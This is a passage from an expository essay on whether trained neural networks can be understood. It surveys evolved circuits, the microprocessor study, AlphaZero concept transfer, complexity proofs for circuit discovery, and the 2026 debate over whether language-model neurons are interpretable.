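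The reader in the last calculation would get through those 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes, in nine seconds. So a system's maker can have a complete and very short description of its settings and still be baffled by it. In Humphreys's terms, Thompson knew every setting but not which elements were relevant, and some of the relevant elements were apparently properties of the silicon that the settings don't describe.

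Large neural networks don't have that problem because they run as software. Apart from small effects such as rounding, the weights and the code determine the output, so Thompson's circuit is a weaker precedent for step 2 than it first appears. But exotic physics can't fully explain why evolved circuits are hard to understand. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a later experiment with evolved oscillators, in which Bird and Layzell found that even the designs that followed the normal rules were often hard to analyse.

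*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, an article in a computing magazine, raises the question in its subtitle of whether people need to understand such circuits. For some purposes they don't, because an engineer can put a circuit they don't understand inside a simpler one that detects failures and resets it to a safe state. Only the simpler circuit then needs a full explanation. This works if someone can recognise a failure, which is much harder with a system that writes legal advice than with a tone detector.

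### The microprocessor

By contrast, people completely understand the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and some early games machines. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors so precisely that a simulation could run the original games. The simulation produces about 1.5 GB of data a second, so in eleven seconds it produces more than a person reads in a lifetime.

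Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happens to need in a way the others don't, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". An analysis of the wiring also sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.

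Engineering students learn how a chip works with hardly any reference to individual transistors. They learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

So scientists can have full access to a perfectly understandable system, predict its every state by simulation, run any experiment they like and still not understand it. The failure of today's methods on a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model is beyond human comprehension. However, nobody designed neural networks in levels so that other people could follow them, as engineers did with the chip, and there may be no equivalent of the students' description to find.

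Jonas and Kording also discuss how to test whether someone understands a system. One test, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether someone can repair a broken copy. Another is whether someone can replace a part with an artificial one that does the same job. These tests seem better than asking researchers whether they feel they understand the system, because people can fail them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

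AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

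They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, in other words a list of numbers v. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. Write z⁺ for the network's activity at some point on the line it prefers, and z⁻ for its activity at the same point on a worse line. The program then looks for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

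at every step. The result measures something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of than the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.)

Most of these directions are no use for teaching, because they are already familiar or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This eliminated 97.6% of them. A comparison with human games then eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

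The grandmasters first solved some puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's answers to those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their individual scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

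In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one line, White can give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the provocation clever and could explain part of the reason for it.

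This is fairly good evidence that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was merely unknown to people, and that they could learn it. But the study had only four players, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the first set may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. The concepts had also passed a test of teachability, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. And the lessons seem not to have conveyed one concept, which was to value space above lost material. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a player who found the right move before the lesson but not in a later puzzle, and suggests that the concept may need more examples.

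It is also unclear what kind of understanding the players gained. They could often say why a particular move was good, but Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports concerns that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands, probably soon, but he thinks other tools might break them into manageable pieces.

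### Computational irreducibility

None of these cases shows that people could *never* understand a system. Showing that would take an argument about what is possible in principle, and the best-known one comes from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. Working out what day of the week it will be 10,000 days from now is reducible, because you can divide by seven and use the remainder instead of counting day by day. In passages quoted by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Wolfram argues that training finds whatever works, whether or not people can understand it, and that its successes probably depend on irreducible processes. People can trace every step of such a system and see that it "happens to work", but there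 will be no high-level explanation of why.

The argument depends on trained networks being irreducible, which is so far a conjecture. Some evidence suggests that they are at least partly reducible. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can shrink networks that recognise photographs from millions of weights to about 100,000 and keep them working. If a much smaller network can replace a computation, that computation had a shortcut. This only weakens the premise, though, because a person still can't read the 100,000 weights that remain.

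The argument also assumes that an irreducible process can't be explained, which seems wrong. Irreducibility means there is no shortcut to predicting a process in full detail. Nobody has such a shortcut for the path of every molecule in a gas, but a few quantities like temperature and pressure describe the gas's behaviour very well. Lillicrap and Kording object that gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, while the cells of a brain may each be different and carry the effects of a lifetime. This is a fair reason to doubt that networks must have similar summary quantities, but it doesn't show that they can't have them.

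Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle to predicting a frozen model than to predicting the weather, because the model's owner can run an exact copy of it as often as they like, while a meteorologist can't copy the atmosphere.

### Spontaneous order

Ball extends Wolfram's argument using the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of spontaneous order, which is much the same as self-organisation in the everyday sense. Ball counts markets, evolution, brains, crystals and neural networks as examples, and argues that such orders are "almost always inscrutable" because they come from a long search for what works, without a plan.

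Neural networks roughly fit that description, but a system can organise itself without being inscrutable. Crystals are on Ball's own list, and physicists explain them in great detail. Nobody designed the induction head that developed in a stripped-down transformer, yet it could be reduced to three numbers. Even the bread market is only partly inscrutable. Nobody can list everything that will affect tomorrow's price, but it is easy to see why a bad harvest raises it. When a system grows without a plan, researchers have good reason to expect a mess and to be suspicious of neat stories about it, but not to think that the mess has no explanation.

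*Epistemic Opacity*, a philosophy thesis (Schoeman, 2024), reaches a similar conclusion from the similarity between neural networks and brains. It argues that opacity is an emergent feature of a complex system and so may not be a problem at all. But one of Schoeman's two criteria for emergence is that scientists have difficulty explaining the feature satisfactorily. Anything opaque automatically meets that criterion, so this half of the argument can't explain why networks are opaque or show whether they will stay that way.

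Ball's conclusion is more moderate than step 2. Ball doubts that people will ever make neural networks perfectly explainable or predictable, partly because much of what the networks contain may be too rare to detect. But Ball expects engineers to make them fairly predictable, perhaps very. Someone could agree with this and still think people will understand these systems well enough for most purposes.

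### Proofs that finding circuits is hard

Computer scientists have tried to replace intuitions like these with theorems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much work it takes to find the part of a network that is responsible for a behaviour. One of their problems goes like this. Given a network M, an input x and a number u, find a set C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed:

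C(x) = M(x), with C no larger than u

If C is small, it is the beginning of an explanation, because people can ignore the rest of the network for that input.

Trying every set is impractical, because a network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ sets of neurons, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, and most computer scientists believe it does not. Restricting the problem to networks with few layers doesn't help.나Accepting a set that is nearly the smallest doesn't help either, since no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a set that works for every possible input, not just x, is even harder.

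This is the most rigorous of the arguments for a limit, and the only one that applies to computers as well as people. It rests on a theorem about computation, so an AI system that helps researchers interpret networks would face the same barrier.

But the theorem is about the worst case, and the networks that training produces might not be among the hard ones. The local version of the problem, with a single input x, can be translated into a logic puzzle called satisfiability, which is also hard in the worst case but which existing programs often solve reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other and often find circuits that stop matching the network on new inputs. That is a reasonable reading, although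 these failures might equally mean that the methods are still new.

A larger gap in the argument is that people don't usually need the smallest explanation. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to solve a more modest problem, which is to find a set of neurons that reproduces the output and one neuron in that set whose removal changes it. A researcher can remove the network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is the one that changes it, and the set is whatever was left just before that removal. For 300 neurons this takes at most 300 steps. The set may contain many useless neurons, but the researcher has learned something true about how the network produces its answer and can build on it.

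The theorem also concerns the search for an explanation, not the explanation itself. A short explanation might take enormous effort to find but be easy to follow once found, as is often the case with mathematical proofs.

### Is there always a short explanation?

One possible objection is that there may be no short explanation to find, and a simple counting argument supports this. N bits have 2ᴺ possible settings, but there are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten bits shorter. Each description can stand for only one setting, so fewer than one setting in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. The 27-billion-weight model has 432 billion bits, and almost no files of that length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

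The mathematics is correct, but it applies to files picked at random. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit data full of regularities, such as grammar, arithmetic and the shapes of objects, and a network that predicts such data well has probably learned some of those regularities. Some details of the weights also have no effect on what the network does, so an explanation can leave them out.

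Lillicrap and Kording make a better version of the argument, using facts about the world instead of random files. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts. People can recognise perhaps 30,000 kinds of object and know a lot about each, so any system that knows as much must store a great deal of information that nobody can compress. A complete description of the system would therefore be very long.

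This seems correct, and it rules out understanding a language model in one sense the phrase might have, that of having a short text from which someone could reconstruct everything the model does. But people can understand things that can't be summarised. Everyone understands how a telephone directory works, for example, because its entries are in alphabetical order and don't affect one another. People could understand a language model in the same sense if it is mostly a store of facts with a manageable way of looking them up, but not, or at least not all at once, if its contents interact as the considerations in a game of Go do.

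Approximate explanations make a network's complexity less of a problem, because an explanation usually only has to answer a particular question, such as whether a model that assesses loans is using the applicant's postcode. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that compressing the network into a simpler description doesn't solve the problem. In a domain like Go, a player who follows a simplified set of rules will lose to one who doesn't. Their conclusion is right if the explanation has to replace the network.

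### A network that people understand in full

The clearest evidence against a general limit is that in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a single-layer transformer trained on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer correctly on pairs left out of its training.

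The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were the position of a hand on the clock. For a number a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that fixes how many times the hand goes round as a runs through all the hours. It then combines the two inputs using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score of

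cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is one hour out would score 0.998, which is dangerously close. The network solves this by using several values of k and adding up the scores. Each k has different near misses, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Nobody had programmed angles or trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by editing the network's activity. When they removed the few frequencies in the explanation, the network failed, and when they removed the others, it kept working. The network organised itself in the sense of step 1, and people understand its algorithm, can use it to predict the network's answers and know which parts to remove to make it fail. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's prediction that there are limits to the explainability of *any* neural network,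 including ones far simpler than today's best models.

How the network learned also bears on Wolfram's claim that training has no reason to produce anything understandable. Networks on tasks like this first memorise their examples, appear to make no progress for a long time, and then quite suddenly begin to get new cases right, which researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network's internal complexity usually falls during this change, as it replaces many memorised cases with a more compact solution. Training doesn't reward a network for being understandable, but it can favour short solutions, which are the kind people have a chance of understanding.

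The modular-addition network refutes the claim that trained networks are incomprehensible by nature, but it is one small network trained on a favourable task. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, has a short rule that the network could learn and people could find. Most of what a language model learns from text has no such rule. A model may also store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which would make even its short rules hard to see. Researchers can find out how much of a large language model people can understand only by examining that model.

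## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers who study the inside of a large network usually begin by asking what each neuron does. For several years most of them thought this question had no good answer, but in late 2026 some changed their minds.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and five colleagues wrote that they had been surprised by how approachable it was. They could follow how neurons that detect curves feed into one that detects circles, and how neurons that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues feed into one that detects dogs' heads. Some groups of connections amounted to simple logic, such as AND and OR.

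Other neurons did not fit this pattern. The most famous responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that look unrelated. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding a circuit. When the cat-and-car neuron sends a strong signal to a later neuron, nobody can tell from that signal alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.

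### More directions than dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms, which people often use interchangeably. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one theory of why it happens. A neuron might be polysemantic for some other reason.

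*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so the network gains nothing at this size, but 10,000 neurons form nearly 50 million pairs. The drawback is that neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs. Combinations can also be ambiguous, because all three neurons fire whether a text mentions a cat and a chair or a cat and some bread.

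The general version of the idea uses directions instead of pairs. With n neurons, the activity at any moment is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space, as with the chess concepts in AlphaZero. The dot product of the activity and the direction, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. If two directions of length 1 are perpendicular, their dot product is 0, so measuring one concept picks up nothing of the other.

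Only n directions can all be perpendicular to one another. In a plane that means two, and allowing angles of 80 or 100 degrees instead of exactly 90 doesn't make room for a third. In high dimensions, though, a little slack makes an enormous difference. To see why, build directions at random, with every entry either +1/√n or −1/√n on the toss of a coin. The dot product of two such directions is an average of n random signs, so it is usually close to 0. The chance that it exceeds some tolerance ε, in either direction, is at most

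2e^(−nε²/2)

Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that *any* pair exceeds the tolerance is less than m²e^(−nε²/2). As long as

m ≤ e^(nε²/4)

that chance is below 1, which means that at least one set of m directions must exist in which every pair is within the tolerance. Take a tolerance of 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees. With 1,000 neurons, there is room for at least e¹⁰ directions, or about 22,000. With 10,000 neurons, there is room for e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

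The small overlaps add up. If k concepts are active at once, reading one of them picks up noise of roughly √(k/n) from the others, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 neurons and ten active concepts, the noise is about 0.1, which is tolerable. With 1,000 active concepts, it is about 1, as strong as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. This seems plausible for language, because a sentence about one subject, such as bread, rarely involves many others.

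If networks store concepts this way, individual neurons are the wrong unit to study. Each neuron contributes a little to thousands of directions, and the mix of concepts that share it is close to arbitrary.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers responded by trying to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It takes the activity x, computes the longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

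f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training minimises

(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first part rewards an accurate copy. The second part penalises every entry in use, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution describes each moment with a few entries, called features, and researchers hope that these match the concepts that overlap in the original network. They name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *The Story So Far* describes one early success, a feature for "God" in a model with 512 neurons, and the excitement and tens of millions of dollars that followed.

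But the copies were not very good. Researchers can test one by replacing x with x̂ and running the rest of the language model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was for one sparse autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage as a rise in loss, the average error in predicting the next word. Loss gets much harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

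In 2024 Olah also worried that some features might be too rare for anyone to observe. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers can't see. A feature that is active once in every ten billion words may well not appear in a sample of that size, and a sparse autoencoder can't learn a feature that its training data never activates. Yet that feature might matter a great deal in a conversation where it is active.

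By November 2025 OpenAI was trying a different approach, training models to work in simpler, more traceable steps. Its report on this work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes ordinary networks as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The approach might lead to readable networks, but it doesn't make the ones already in use easier to understand.

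### Cammarata's rereading

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's five co-authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the founding examples, and that people can study a network's own neurons without untangling anything first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup with a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

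He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. If so, the neuron detects a single feature that people had failed to recognise. Testing this could answer a sceptic's objection that any two things have something in common if one looks for long enough. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car, and should stop responding to a cat when someone edits the V out.

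The other founding example was a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019 and thought it showed superposition, with the car signal stored in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. That is surprisingly little evidence for a theory that redirected a whole field, although the theory also had support from a geometric argument that is still correct.

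His stronger evidence comes from retraining the image network. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the wiring that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, changing the wiring should not have fixed the problem.

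He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, neurons covered broader categories, so that one car neuron stood for many kinds of car, while in a larger network it split into neurons for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. The result is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, though he judged what counts as interpretable and the hypothesis was his own. A network that only has to name objects may also be much tidier than one that writes legal advice.

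### Ninety per cent of what?

Recent estimates of how many neurons in language models can be understood are much higher than earlier ones. A 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored neurons from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

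A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. In most current language models, a neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and its output is

a = s(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of numbers arriving from earlier layers, and s is a function that turns negative totals into almost nothing and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The first factor works like a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, and so can the output. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, which is reasonable, since a high positive output and a high negative one have opposite effects on the layers that follow. But it makes the count more favourable. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two jobs, and yet both of its poles pass.

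The 2023 and 2026 figures also differ in the models, the tools and the standard of success, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is due to each. Cammarata gives an example where a better tool changed the conclusion. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often responding where the next word would be "boat". The earlier tool had missed this because it only covered the preceding words.

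He acknowledges that the 90% depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". He thinks much of what still looks polysemantic results from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would make sense to someone who had watched the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, and the two could argue indefinitely about whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are related. Chains of association can connect almost anything, so the idea needs a limit on how long a chain can be before its ends count as different things.

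### Removing neurons and predicting them

One way to avoid arguments about relatedness is to measure what neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) did this before Goodfire. It showed that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

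In November, Goodfire reported its own measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists three ways neurons could have proved useless for understanding a network. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too many different things for a short description to cover, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The team tested all three possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this type of model, many neurons belong to separate groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

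For every token, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts, and loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of this activity therefore has little effect on the model's predictions, and someone who wants to explain an output can concentrate on the few neurons that fire strongly.

The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong firings by function, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which suggests that Olah's worry still partly applies. Neurons are easier to count than hidden features, but a neuron can still have a mode that nobody has seen yet.

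Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. The team gave the descriptions to a separate "judge" model and tested them in three ways:

- Using only the description, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's output token by token where the neuron was highly active. The team removed the real neuron, put in the simulated values, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The answer was 73% of what they considered repairable.
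- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token collection.

Only the simulation comes close to the test Jonas and Kording recommended for the microprocessor, which was to replace a part with an artificial one that does the same job. That makes it the most impressive of the three, though at 73% the descriptions still left out about a quarter of what mattered. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. A harder test would use passages about Utah.

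Several outsiders examined these results within weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that all the sparsity figures come from one model, and that the team left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together and the weakest are removed, keeping 12% is enough for the same 2.9% rise in loss. Models without experts needed to keep more, for example between 21.5% and 37.9% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The general finding therefore still holds, but in a weaker form.

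inneratom-ai also found that the router may be responsible for some of the tidiness. An expert's neurons look very selective, but they only ever receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. A direct test of Cammarata's 90% is also still to come.

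Bushnaq's warning about loss applies to neurons too. Even a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a sizeable share of a good model's training. The weak activity could also matter most in rare cases that hardly affect the average. On similar grounds, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that explanations should be tested on unfamiliar inputs, such as nonsense text, patterns that a model must learn on the spot, and prompts designed to make it misbehave. The essay also proposes a good minimum standard, that an explanation should tell people more about what a model will do than they would learn from the prompt alone.

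### A neuron that adds "John"

Two researchers at Anthropic approached neurons from the other end. In a transformer, a running list of numbers called the residual stream passes through all the layers, and each neuron adds something to it:

new stream = old stream + a × w

Here *a* is the neuron's output, which changes from word to word, and *w* is a list of weights that stays the same. Most earlier work was on what makes *a* high. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what *w* contributes to the model's answer.

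One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention John, which may help to explain why earlier surveys found so few neurons that made sense.

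Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to that fact. So facts are spread across many neurons, as people had thought, but can still be interpreted.

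The 1% is a narrow result because it covers only concepts that a neuron adds "at once". A neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another would pass. The John neuron also can't show whether a model is processing a question about passwords or the Bible, since the two questions share only the name. Its job is simple to describe, but it explains only one small step in each answer.

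These results don't refute superposition everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because overlapping everything would create too much noise, correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved, and the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Arithmetic supports the last point. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and all of them add to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for every dimension, so their contributions can't all be perpendicular.

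This would explain how both sides could study the same networks and find different things. Sparse autoencoders are often applied to the residual stream, where features have to overlap, while Cammarata and his colleagues look at neurons, where features may not have to. This is still a hypothesis, and it applies to models that are close to full capacity.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict those emotions. It compared so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

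*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. In one, a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones to some extent, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found features that looked interpretable.

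The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, and to take seriously only findings that go beyond those from the copy. This comparison is badly needed for the 90% figure, because someone who looks for a common feature in the passages that excite a neuron most will often find one even if none exists. Checking whether a description predicts when the neuron fires may not be a reliable test either. A neuron with random weights might happen to respond to a few particular words, and a description that listed them would predict its firing very well.

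The results from removing neurons are harder to dismiss. A random network is already bad at predicting text, so removing a neuron does no real damage for a description to repair. The 73% therefore depends on something the model learned. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in the same model. This is a sensible way to check whether neurons are special, but it can't show what the method would find in a model that had learned nothing.

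*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, a problem that a random copy can't solve. Networks often have more than one route to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. If removing a neuron changes nothing, the neuron may have been idle, or it may have had a backup. This is also a reason for caution about the 92.2%, because the strong neurons that remained might have compensated for the weak ones.

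### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock-face network, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

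Potts's word "hunch" was fair in October, when most of the evidence about language models was one person's preliminary audit. It is less fair after the November studies, whose results could have gone the other way. But his other point still holds, and Cammarata partly concedes it. In the same report, Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

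Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they are shares of different things. Cammarata's is a share of the neurons that somebody can label, and Hilton's is a share of everything that goes on inside a model. If somebody wrote an accurate twenty-word description of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the descriptions would total about 9 million words. A reader who would need several lifetimes to read the file of weights could finish them in eleven weeks. That reader would know what every neuron is for, but would still not know everything that goes on inside the model.

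Now compare the descriptions with what they describe. Each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of g, u and w, or 12,288 altogether, and at 16 bits per weight that is 196,608 bits. Twenty words of English contain perhaps 200 bits:

200 / 196,608 ≈ 0.1%

By this measure, labels for every neuron would capture about a thousandth of the information in the neurons. Hilton may have reached his figure differently, and this comparison understates how much the labels explain, because many of those bits make no difference to what the model does. But it shows that a figure far below 1% is possible even if every neuron has a label.

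The labels mostly leave out how the neurons work together. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and a reader can't tell from a description like "adds the name John" which other neurons will strengthen, cancel or redirect that contribution in a given sentence. Even after inneratom-ai removed the weak neurons, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons for each token. Jonas and Kording had the same problem on a smaller scale with the microprocessor. Their methods didn't reveal how the chip ran Donkey Kong, even though everybody knew what a transistor does.

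The evidence supports step 2 if that step means that nobody can currently explain how a large language model produces most of its answers, which both camps accept. It counts against the stronger reading that the model's parts are too tangled for anyone ever to understand. A better test of progress than either percentage would be to replace a model's neurons with their descriptions, thousands at a time, and see how many can be replaced before the model stops working.

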